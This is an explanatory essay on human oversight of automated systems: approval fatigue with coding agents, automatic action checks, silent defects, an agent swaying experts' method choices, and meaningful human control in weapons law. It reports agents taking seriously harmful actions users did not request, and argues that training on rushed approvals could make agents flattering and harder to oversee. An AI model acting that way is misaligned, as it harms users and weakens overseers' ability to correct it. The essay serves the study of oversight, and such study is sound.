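When the agent finishes, the programmer's job shifts from approving commands to deciding whether the code does what they wanted. The agent's edits may span a dozen files that the programmer never opened. Even if they judged every command safe to run, the program could still charge customers the wrong amount.

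### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to a coding agent's permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

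The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, a program that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
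|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check and the tester had both been able to stop a command, they would have stopped

937 + 6 = 943

of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to the machine therefore raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. If their catches had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have refused about 16, given their overall detection rate of 13.6 per cent. Perhaps the commands that the check missed were also harder for the testers to spot, so that the two checks, like the reports from the two Patriot batteries, were not independent.

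The testers also did worse as they answered more requests, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check did equally well throughout. The decline resembles Mackworth's results, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it reflects a comparison between people who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

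It is also unclear whether the later testers had become worse at recognising dangerous commands or just less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory could separate these explanations, but this requires the rate at which testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic has not published. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate throughout, their sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, which is close to guessing. But if that rate fell from 3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, their sensitivity did not change.

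### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were paid to finish a session in a test environment, so they may have read commands less carefully than someone whose own customer records are at stake. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. Real projects probably contain far fewer than one dangerous command per session, which would tend to make people less watchful.

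Anthropic makes both the agent and the automatic check, and it published the results to explain why it was making the check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The main number missing from the results is how many harmless commands the check blocks. This matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent in this experiment but been useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using the check, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action, but that figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones.

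Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the automatic check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their work and caution.

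None of these objections seems large enough to explain the gap between 14 and 89 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through a stream of requests catch very little. It tells us less about people who review a single command before running it on a company's live systems, a practice Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes.

### Why people refuse plans but not commands

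Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many do so by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if 999 in a thousand were harmless. Most probably are harmless. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, and these included actions such as sending an email to a customer.

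Reading every request carefully may not even be worthwhile. Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day, needs half a minute to read each one properly, and meets one dangerous command in 10,000. They would spend 50 minutes a day reading, and over the 100 days it takes for the dangerous command to turn up, that comes to

100 × 50 = 5,000 minutes,

or about 83 hours. This might be a fair price for protecting a bank's database, but hardly for a hobby project. Many users had evidently decided that it was too much. By June 2026 almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let through nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

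Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work, 13 times the rate for single requests. They may read plans more carefully because a plan arrives once per task, in ordinary language, while commands come by the dozen and can be hard to decipher.

But plans may also deserve rejection more often. The agent has to guess what the programmer wants, so a reasonable plan can still be wrong for the project. Programmers often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they think the plan is unsafe. An Anthropic usage study of about 400,000 sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions and left most decisions about execution to the agent. That division of labour would probably lead to more disagreement over plans even if people read everything with equal care.

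So the contrast shows that people who work with agents do not agree to everything, but it does not establish that they would catch a dangerous plan. To find out, researchers would have to plant serious faults in plans and in commands and compare how often people noticed each.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

A browser game gives a rough idea of what would happen if dangerous commands were common, which the experiment can't show. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* invited readers to approve or deny an agent's commands for one minute. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed one threat in three, in more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

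Players therefore caught about 67 per cent of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent. The vigilance experiments would lead us to expect the players to catch more. But the players also knew they were looking for threats, had chosen to play, and saw different commands, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from how common the threats were.

The players also blocked many harmless commands. Fifty-nine per cent blocked one that set up a company's internal source of software packages, and 45 per cent blocked one that cleared out old build files. Someone this suspicious at work would stop the agent every few minutes and probably soon look for the setting that turns the requests off.

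Misses rose towards the end of the minute, which the site's author attributes to fatigue. But 60 seconds may be too short for fatigue to set in. The players made about ten decisions per game, or one every six seconds, so they may just have been hurrying to improve their scores.

### Finished code that looks right

Judging a finished change requires more than spotting a bad command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python programming as intermediate. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic tests. In the other two, it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong.

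Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could submit it. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

Participants readily identified the faulty code when the tests failed. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average rating was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it.

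Few of them had simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, and its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of something like a charge followed by an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero. The researchers traced where each of the 43 failures occurred:

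| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Lapses of attention probably explain some of these, but 37 of the 43 involved some further checking. The most common problem was that people did not know what to look for. This is closer to the difficulty of the crew at Three Mile Island than to Mackworth's missed signals, and taking a break would not have helped someone who did not know to test a refund. Programming skill also helped. Those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven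 advanced programmers.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. But on tasks where they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading or thinking. Software that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily miss this.

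A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this is right, one success was enough to restore their trust, and occasional failures could not be relied on to keep programmers alert. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

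The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the refund task and 8 per cent in another task. They improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The programs were short, and mistakes in them would have no lasting consequences. At work a programmer might care more, but would also have far more code to read.

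### Decisions with no right answer

Some of an agent's choices are between defensible options, so a reviewer has no error to find. For example, an analyst measuring whether farms have become more productive can divide the crop by the area of land or by the money spent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts still make such decisions when an agent does the rest of the work.

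In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis involved four choices, each between two reasonable methods. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know that its preference had been assigned.

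On the four choices of method, participants went with the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, so participants would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But the choices of method also affected the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common one.

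When participants explained themselves, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants could recall most of their decisions accurately, so they had been paying some attention.

This isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because the participants had no evidence against the agent's choice. Accepting a sensible method from a competent assistant is often a good use of time, and an analyst who adopts a colleague's suggestion may also come to think of it as their own. The trial didn't include a comparison with human advisers, so it can't show whether people defer more to agents than to each other. The participants were also doing only an hour's work for an invented client. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne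 es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Even so, the effect is too large to dismiss easily, because a company might use the same agent for hundreds of analyses. The agent's preferences would push all of them the same way, whereas the preferences of a hundred human colleagues would partly cancel out. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that such choices can change a recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would find none.

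The trial also makes the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans look a little less reassuring, because a programmer can reject a plan, discuss it and approve a better one while the agent still decides which alternatives they discuss.

### Several agents at once

Instead of waiting for one agent to finish, a programmer can start a second, and then a third. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used company records to show that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

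The fan-out formula from the study of drones shows why more capable agents do not necessarily let one person run more of them. Suppose an agent works for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. One person can keep

45 / 15 + 1 = 4

agents busy. Now suppose the agents improve and work for 45 minutes at a time, but the programmer needs 15 minutes to review what each one has produced. The answer is still four. The number grows only if review time grows more slowly than the length of the run, and the easiest way to achieve that is to review less carefully.

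The agents at Anthropic seem to queue for attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions. The company's employees have responded partly by building tools to keep track of their agents, which adds to their work.

An agent that waits for an answer does little harm, unlike a car at a dark traffic light, which may hold up an ambulance. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the company's paper does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, a programmer with six waiting agents can deal with them one at a time without being overloaded. But if programmers feel they must keep up, each waiting agent gives them a reason to approve the current request without reading it.

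These records describe one company that sells agents and has unusually strong reasons to use them. They measure how much the agents produce and how long they wait, but not whether people make worse decisions when supervising six agents than when supervising one. An experiment could test that quite easily by planting the same dangerous command or silent defect in sessions with different numbers of agents.

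### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires, so people get worse at it over time. Users must finish a task while judging the safety of every step from text that arrives faster than anyone can read, so they start to approve steps without much thought. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice and become worse at telling good work from bad. Companies may then use these approvals to train the next agent, which would learn to produce whatever tired people approve most readily, such as short, confident summaries.

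The support for these steps is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without reading closely | The planted-command experiment, settings that skip requests, users' own accounts | Research on complacency and automation bias |
| They judge work by surface signs | The silent-defect experiment, studies of working developers | People who trust chatbot answers because they are fluent or cite sources |
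| Their skills fade | Users' own accounts | Pilots, colonoscopy, essay writing with a chatbot |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Research on flattery by chatbots |

The first two rows are fairly convincing. Besides the experiments, a study that Passi co-wrote found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But people can have bad habits like these from their first day with an agent, so the findings do not show that using agents made anyone less able to oversee them.

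The third row matters most to the claim of erosion, but almost all of its evidence comes from outside programming. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have several possible explanations besides lost skill. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less brain activity is roughly what one would expect while a machine is helping, and it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of judgement in programmers. One student interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that her coding skills were "getting rusty", which is plausible but is one person's impression.

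A direct test would measure how well programmers catch planted defects before and after several months in which some use agents heavily and others very little. No study cited in the paper has done this, and the closest existing results are inconclusive. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, too fast for anyone to lose a skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, though a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants also improved between rounds, so they seem to have learned something from an hour of oversight with feedback.

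Usage records are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users who have switched off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions must have caught real problems, but the records don't show which problems the same users missed.

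Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is a good one. The second can work against them, because agents that improve quickly may also make fewer mistakes, and what reaches the finished program depends on both. Suppose programmers now catch 39 per cent of silent defects and in a few years catch only 20 per cent. The share that gets through would rise from 61 to 80 per cent, but an agent that made a quarter fewer such mistakes would cancel this out, since

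0.75 × 80 = 60 per cent

of the original number.

However, the calculation leaves out repair. When a mistake gets through, somebody has to find it in code that no person wrote and perhaps no person has read, possibly while customers are losing money. An agent may be able to do that. If it can't, the company will need a programmer who still has the skills that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about, though that programmer may not have used them for years.

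## Meaningful human control in law and policy

Governments increasingly insist that a person stay involved when machines are used in war and public administration. The most influential account of what that involvement requires is *meaningful human control*. "Meaningful" is the difficult word, because a person can have full authority to stop a machine but no good way of knowing when to stop it.

### From a campaign group to the United Nations

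In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, thought this was too vague. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasts the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper, which described a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds, and said that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step". Somebody always sets the limits of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control rules out almost nothing unless it specifies how much control is enough.

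The group wanted human control over each attack. The people responsible would need information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, and the likely effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer."

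The idea spread quickly. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*). By 2014 the phrase was central to UN discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). In 2016 campaigners at Human Rights Watch and IHRC addressed a memorandum on it, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, to the delegates.

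The United States objected that the word "meaningful" was subjective and ambiguous. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that in May 2025 the American delegation went further and argued that existing law does not require human control at all. Instead of "meaningful", the UN negotiators settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2024 their draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft described such judgement and control as "needed" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it.

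### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it.

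Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the captain of a ship with a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles has a strong reason not to hit an airliner. If the gun reliably holds its fire when an airliner passes, it tracks that reason, even though nobody approves each shot. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed this condition because its criteria did not reflect which missiles Iraq had.

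The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The officer who chose the gun's settings might qualify, but a conscript who spent one morning learning which buttons to press would not.

This account treats control as separate from operating the machine. A machine can meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and can fail both even when a person approves every action. The account fits the evidence on vigilance well because it does not depend on somebody staying alert for hours. But it is harder to apply, because no system responds to every relevant reason, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for how many it may miss. The people involved may also have different reasons, as when a commander wants speed and a designer wants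 caution. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more of a philosophy than a theory that engineers can act on directly.

### What three sets of rules require of the person

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" civilian systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams, and Article 26 adds duties for the organisations using them. The UN text, *Rolling text* (2025), is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), the body that has led the talks.

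| | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | A human assesses the legal obligations; people can deactivate the weapon, or it disables itself |
| Information | Interface that trained operators readily understand, with feedback on the system's status | Overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Understandable interface; users understand the weapon's limits |
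| Skill | Training for operators and commanders | Competence and training | Training on the weapon and on the rules for its use |
| Time to decide | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Workload | No limit | No limit, but "necessary support" | Limits on what the weapon does, none on how many weapons one person supervises |

All three sets of rules require more than nominal authority. An organisation that gave an untrained clerk only a stop button would breach Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and would fall well short of the other two. But none of them sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per hour, even though overload consists of having too many decisions to make and too little time for each.

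The general wording arguably covers both. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and a court might well hold that nobody can do this in ten seconds. The same argument applies to "appropriate" judgement in the directive. But whoever interprets the rules may not do so for years, and until then an employer can assume that a fast pace is legal.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, accidentally show how this might look in practice. They asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that marked student tests, telling them that university regulations required a human check. Each person had a sample solution and 82 marked answers to get through in 20 minutes. That comes to

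20 × 60 / 82 ≈ 15 seconds

per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. These overseers had authority, information and expertise. The researchers were collecting ideas for better software and chose the time limit themselves, so the exercise doesn't show how universities would staff such a job. But an overworked department could easily arrive at the same figure.

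Faas and colleagues use a stricter test from Sterz and co-authors, in which overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, are in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly. Rules on authority and training mostly address the ability to intervene and some of the knowledge needed. Exhaustion and motivation depend on shifts, staffing and how dull the work is.

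Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Volvo's test-track experiments with forewarned drivers showed that awareness alone is a weak remedy. The UN draft calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This wording is better in one respect, because it specifies a result and leaves room for more effective measures.

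When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds much less if both people look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name.

The directive deals with time mainly by constraining the weapon. The weapon must complete an engagement within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because militaries have used such weapons for decades, but it covers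 the cases in which the operator has the least time to think.

The EU duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts, that other safety laws cover. The Act excludes military systems.

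### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. Its description of a lethal autonomous weapon covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stressed that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

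The July draft had set out the elements of control in some detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, a rule that only a human can change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". The negotiators instead switched to "control and human judgment", which could in principle leave some of the control to a machine. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. During the final week, campaigners held a side event, listed by the UN disarmament office UNODA, with the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

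Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that other passages were removed altogether, including references to ethics, predictability and explainability. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye stated for the record that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

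Türkiye's point about constant control has some merit, because a rule that somebody must watch a weapon every second would demand the kind of attention that people are worst at. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military target from one hour to the next, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon, and somebody would have to notice the change. Restricting targets in advance therefore reduces how much anyone has to judge under pressure. Earlier drafts included the restriction to military objects by nature, but the July draft did not.

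The convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. On 21 November it agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. The three sets of rules therefore differ in force as well as content. The Defense Department can rewrite the American policy, the relevant part of the European law has not yet taken effect, and the UN text is not binding.

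### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm even if officials follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

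Green argues that all of these policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption. If people can't, the rule provides a false sense of security. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm to decide who gets bail can point to the judge who has the final say, and never has to show that the algorithm is good enough. The vendor can make the same point. The oversight requirement then helps a flawed system get adopted, when the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon it.

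The AI Act requires accuracy, testing and risk management as well as human oversight, so a provider cannot lawfully sell a poor high-risk system just because someone watches it. Green's criticism therefore applies better to rules that make the human the only protection. It also assumes that human checks achieve little, but their effectiveness varies. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while Parasuraman's volunteers did very well when they had only gauges to watch.

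Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. He does not conclude that people should leave everything to machines.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators of automated systems can take the moral and legal blame for a failure even though they had little control over what the machine did. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operators protect the technology and its makers. Two of her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

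Rules on human control could make this worse. If a law requires a named person to approve each decision, a hospital or an army may find it convenient to blame that person for a bad one, whether or not they had any real chance to notice the error. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control.

Blame does not always fall on the operator alone. It did in the Tempe prosecution, but not in the Three Mile Island inquiry or the Air France appeal. Elish's argument also does not imply that every operator is innocent. Someone who streams a television show while supervising a car has done something wrong, even if her employer made it likely, but it is unfair to blame only her.

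### Testing the overseers and moving the blame

Both arguments have a practical reply. Against Green, an organisation can plant mistakes to test whether its overseers catch them. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A law could require a similar test before a human check counts as a safeguard.

Such a test needs to be fairly large. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors. A reviewer who really catches only 86 per cent would still get a perfect score with a probability of

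0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one time in twenty. So a perfect score on 20 errors cannot rule out that one serious mistake in seven gets through. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult if nobody yet knows how the system will fail. And an organisation that tests its staff in a quiet week learns little about the day on which the cases arrive ten times as fast. None of this defeats the reply, and an imperfect test is still much better than assuming that the overseer works.

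Contrary to Elish, the law can place responsibility above the operator. Commanders choose where to use a weapon and how many targets a team has to handle, and designers choose what the operator sees. The UN draft of December 2025 says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would keep states and individuals accountable throughout the weapon's life. This is consistent with the tracing condition, which requires one person who understood the system, but not necessarily the person at the console.

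Criminal responsibility is hard to prove because the law usually looks for a person who knew or should have known what would follow, and hundreds of engineers and officers may each have made a small and defensible choice. Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned of weapons for which no adequate system of legal accountability might be possible. The Air France case shows that companies can be convicted, but the convictions took 17 years and brought only small fines. Civil damages may be the stronger incentive for companies, but they are much harder to win against an army.

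### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Critics of such a pace often divide one number by the other:

24 × 60 / 1,000 = 1.44 minutes,

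or about 86 seconds per target. This looks like proof that nobody can have thought about any of them for long. It isn't, because the division gives the interval between strikes, and a great many people can work at the same time.

A standard result from queueing theory makes the point exactly. In a steady process, the number of cases under review at any moment equals the rate at which they come in multiplied by the time each one takes. At 1,000 a day, about 42 targets arrive per hour. If each one gets ten hours of review, then

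42 × 10 = 420

targets are under review at once. If each gets 86 seconds, there is only one. Both produce the same 1,000 strikes a day, so the pace alone cannot distinguish a careful staff of hundreds from one exhausted officer.

The average is misleading in other ways too. Planners can study a fixed target such as an air base for months before a war, then only need to confirm on the day that nothing has changed. One approval may cover a dozen buildings on the same base. Even if the average time per target were long, some targets could have received only a few seconds each. To find out how long anyone deliberated, one would need to know how many people were involved, when they opened and approved each file, and how often they said no. A high pace is still a reason to ask for these records, because reviewing 1,000 targets a day properly takes a large staff, which the military may not have.

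One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. These explanations call for different remedies. If the file described the building as it had been years earlier, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike in good faith. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the site again. If somebody warned that the building was a school and nobody acted, either the warning did not reach a person with authority or that person disregarded it. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias in the usual sense only if the staff had contrary evidence in front of them.

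Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check the claim while the findings remain secret. Even if the claim is true, it may settle very little. Software that accurately displays an out-of-date record has worked as designed, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system as a whole failed to track the most important fact.

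Responsibility is hard to trace here too. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A designer who cannot find out how a customer used a model is poorly placed to answer for the result, which leaves responsibility with the commanders, who can find out.

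Probably none of the three sets of rules would have helped. The AI Act excludes military use. The directive covers weapons, and software that recommends targets to human staff is arguably not a weapon. The UN description applies to systems that can attack without an operator's intervention, so it would not normally cover a system that sends every recommendation to a person for approval. EJIL: Talk! notes that the description's loose wording might cover analytical software that feeds information to an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. A military could therefore stay outside the UN text by having a person approve each strike, even if that person knows very little about the target.

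## Does more automation always make takeover worse, and what helps?

Even when the law requires a person to stay in charge of a machine, its designers decide how much of the work that person still does. If each added piece of automation makes takeover harder, designers have a reason to automate less than they could. In laboratory experiments, more automation has mostly made takeover harder, but researchers disagree about whether the same is true for trained professionals in complicated plants.

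### The evidence for a trade-off

Designers can automate four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a computer might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage.

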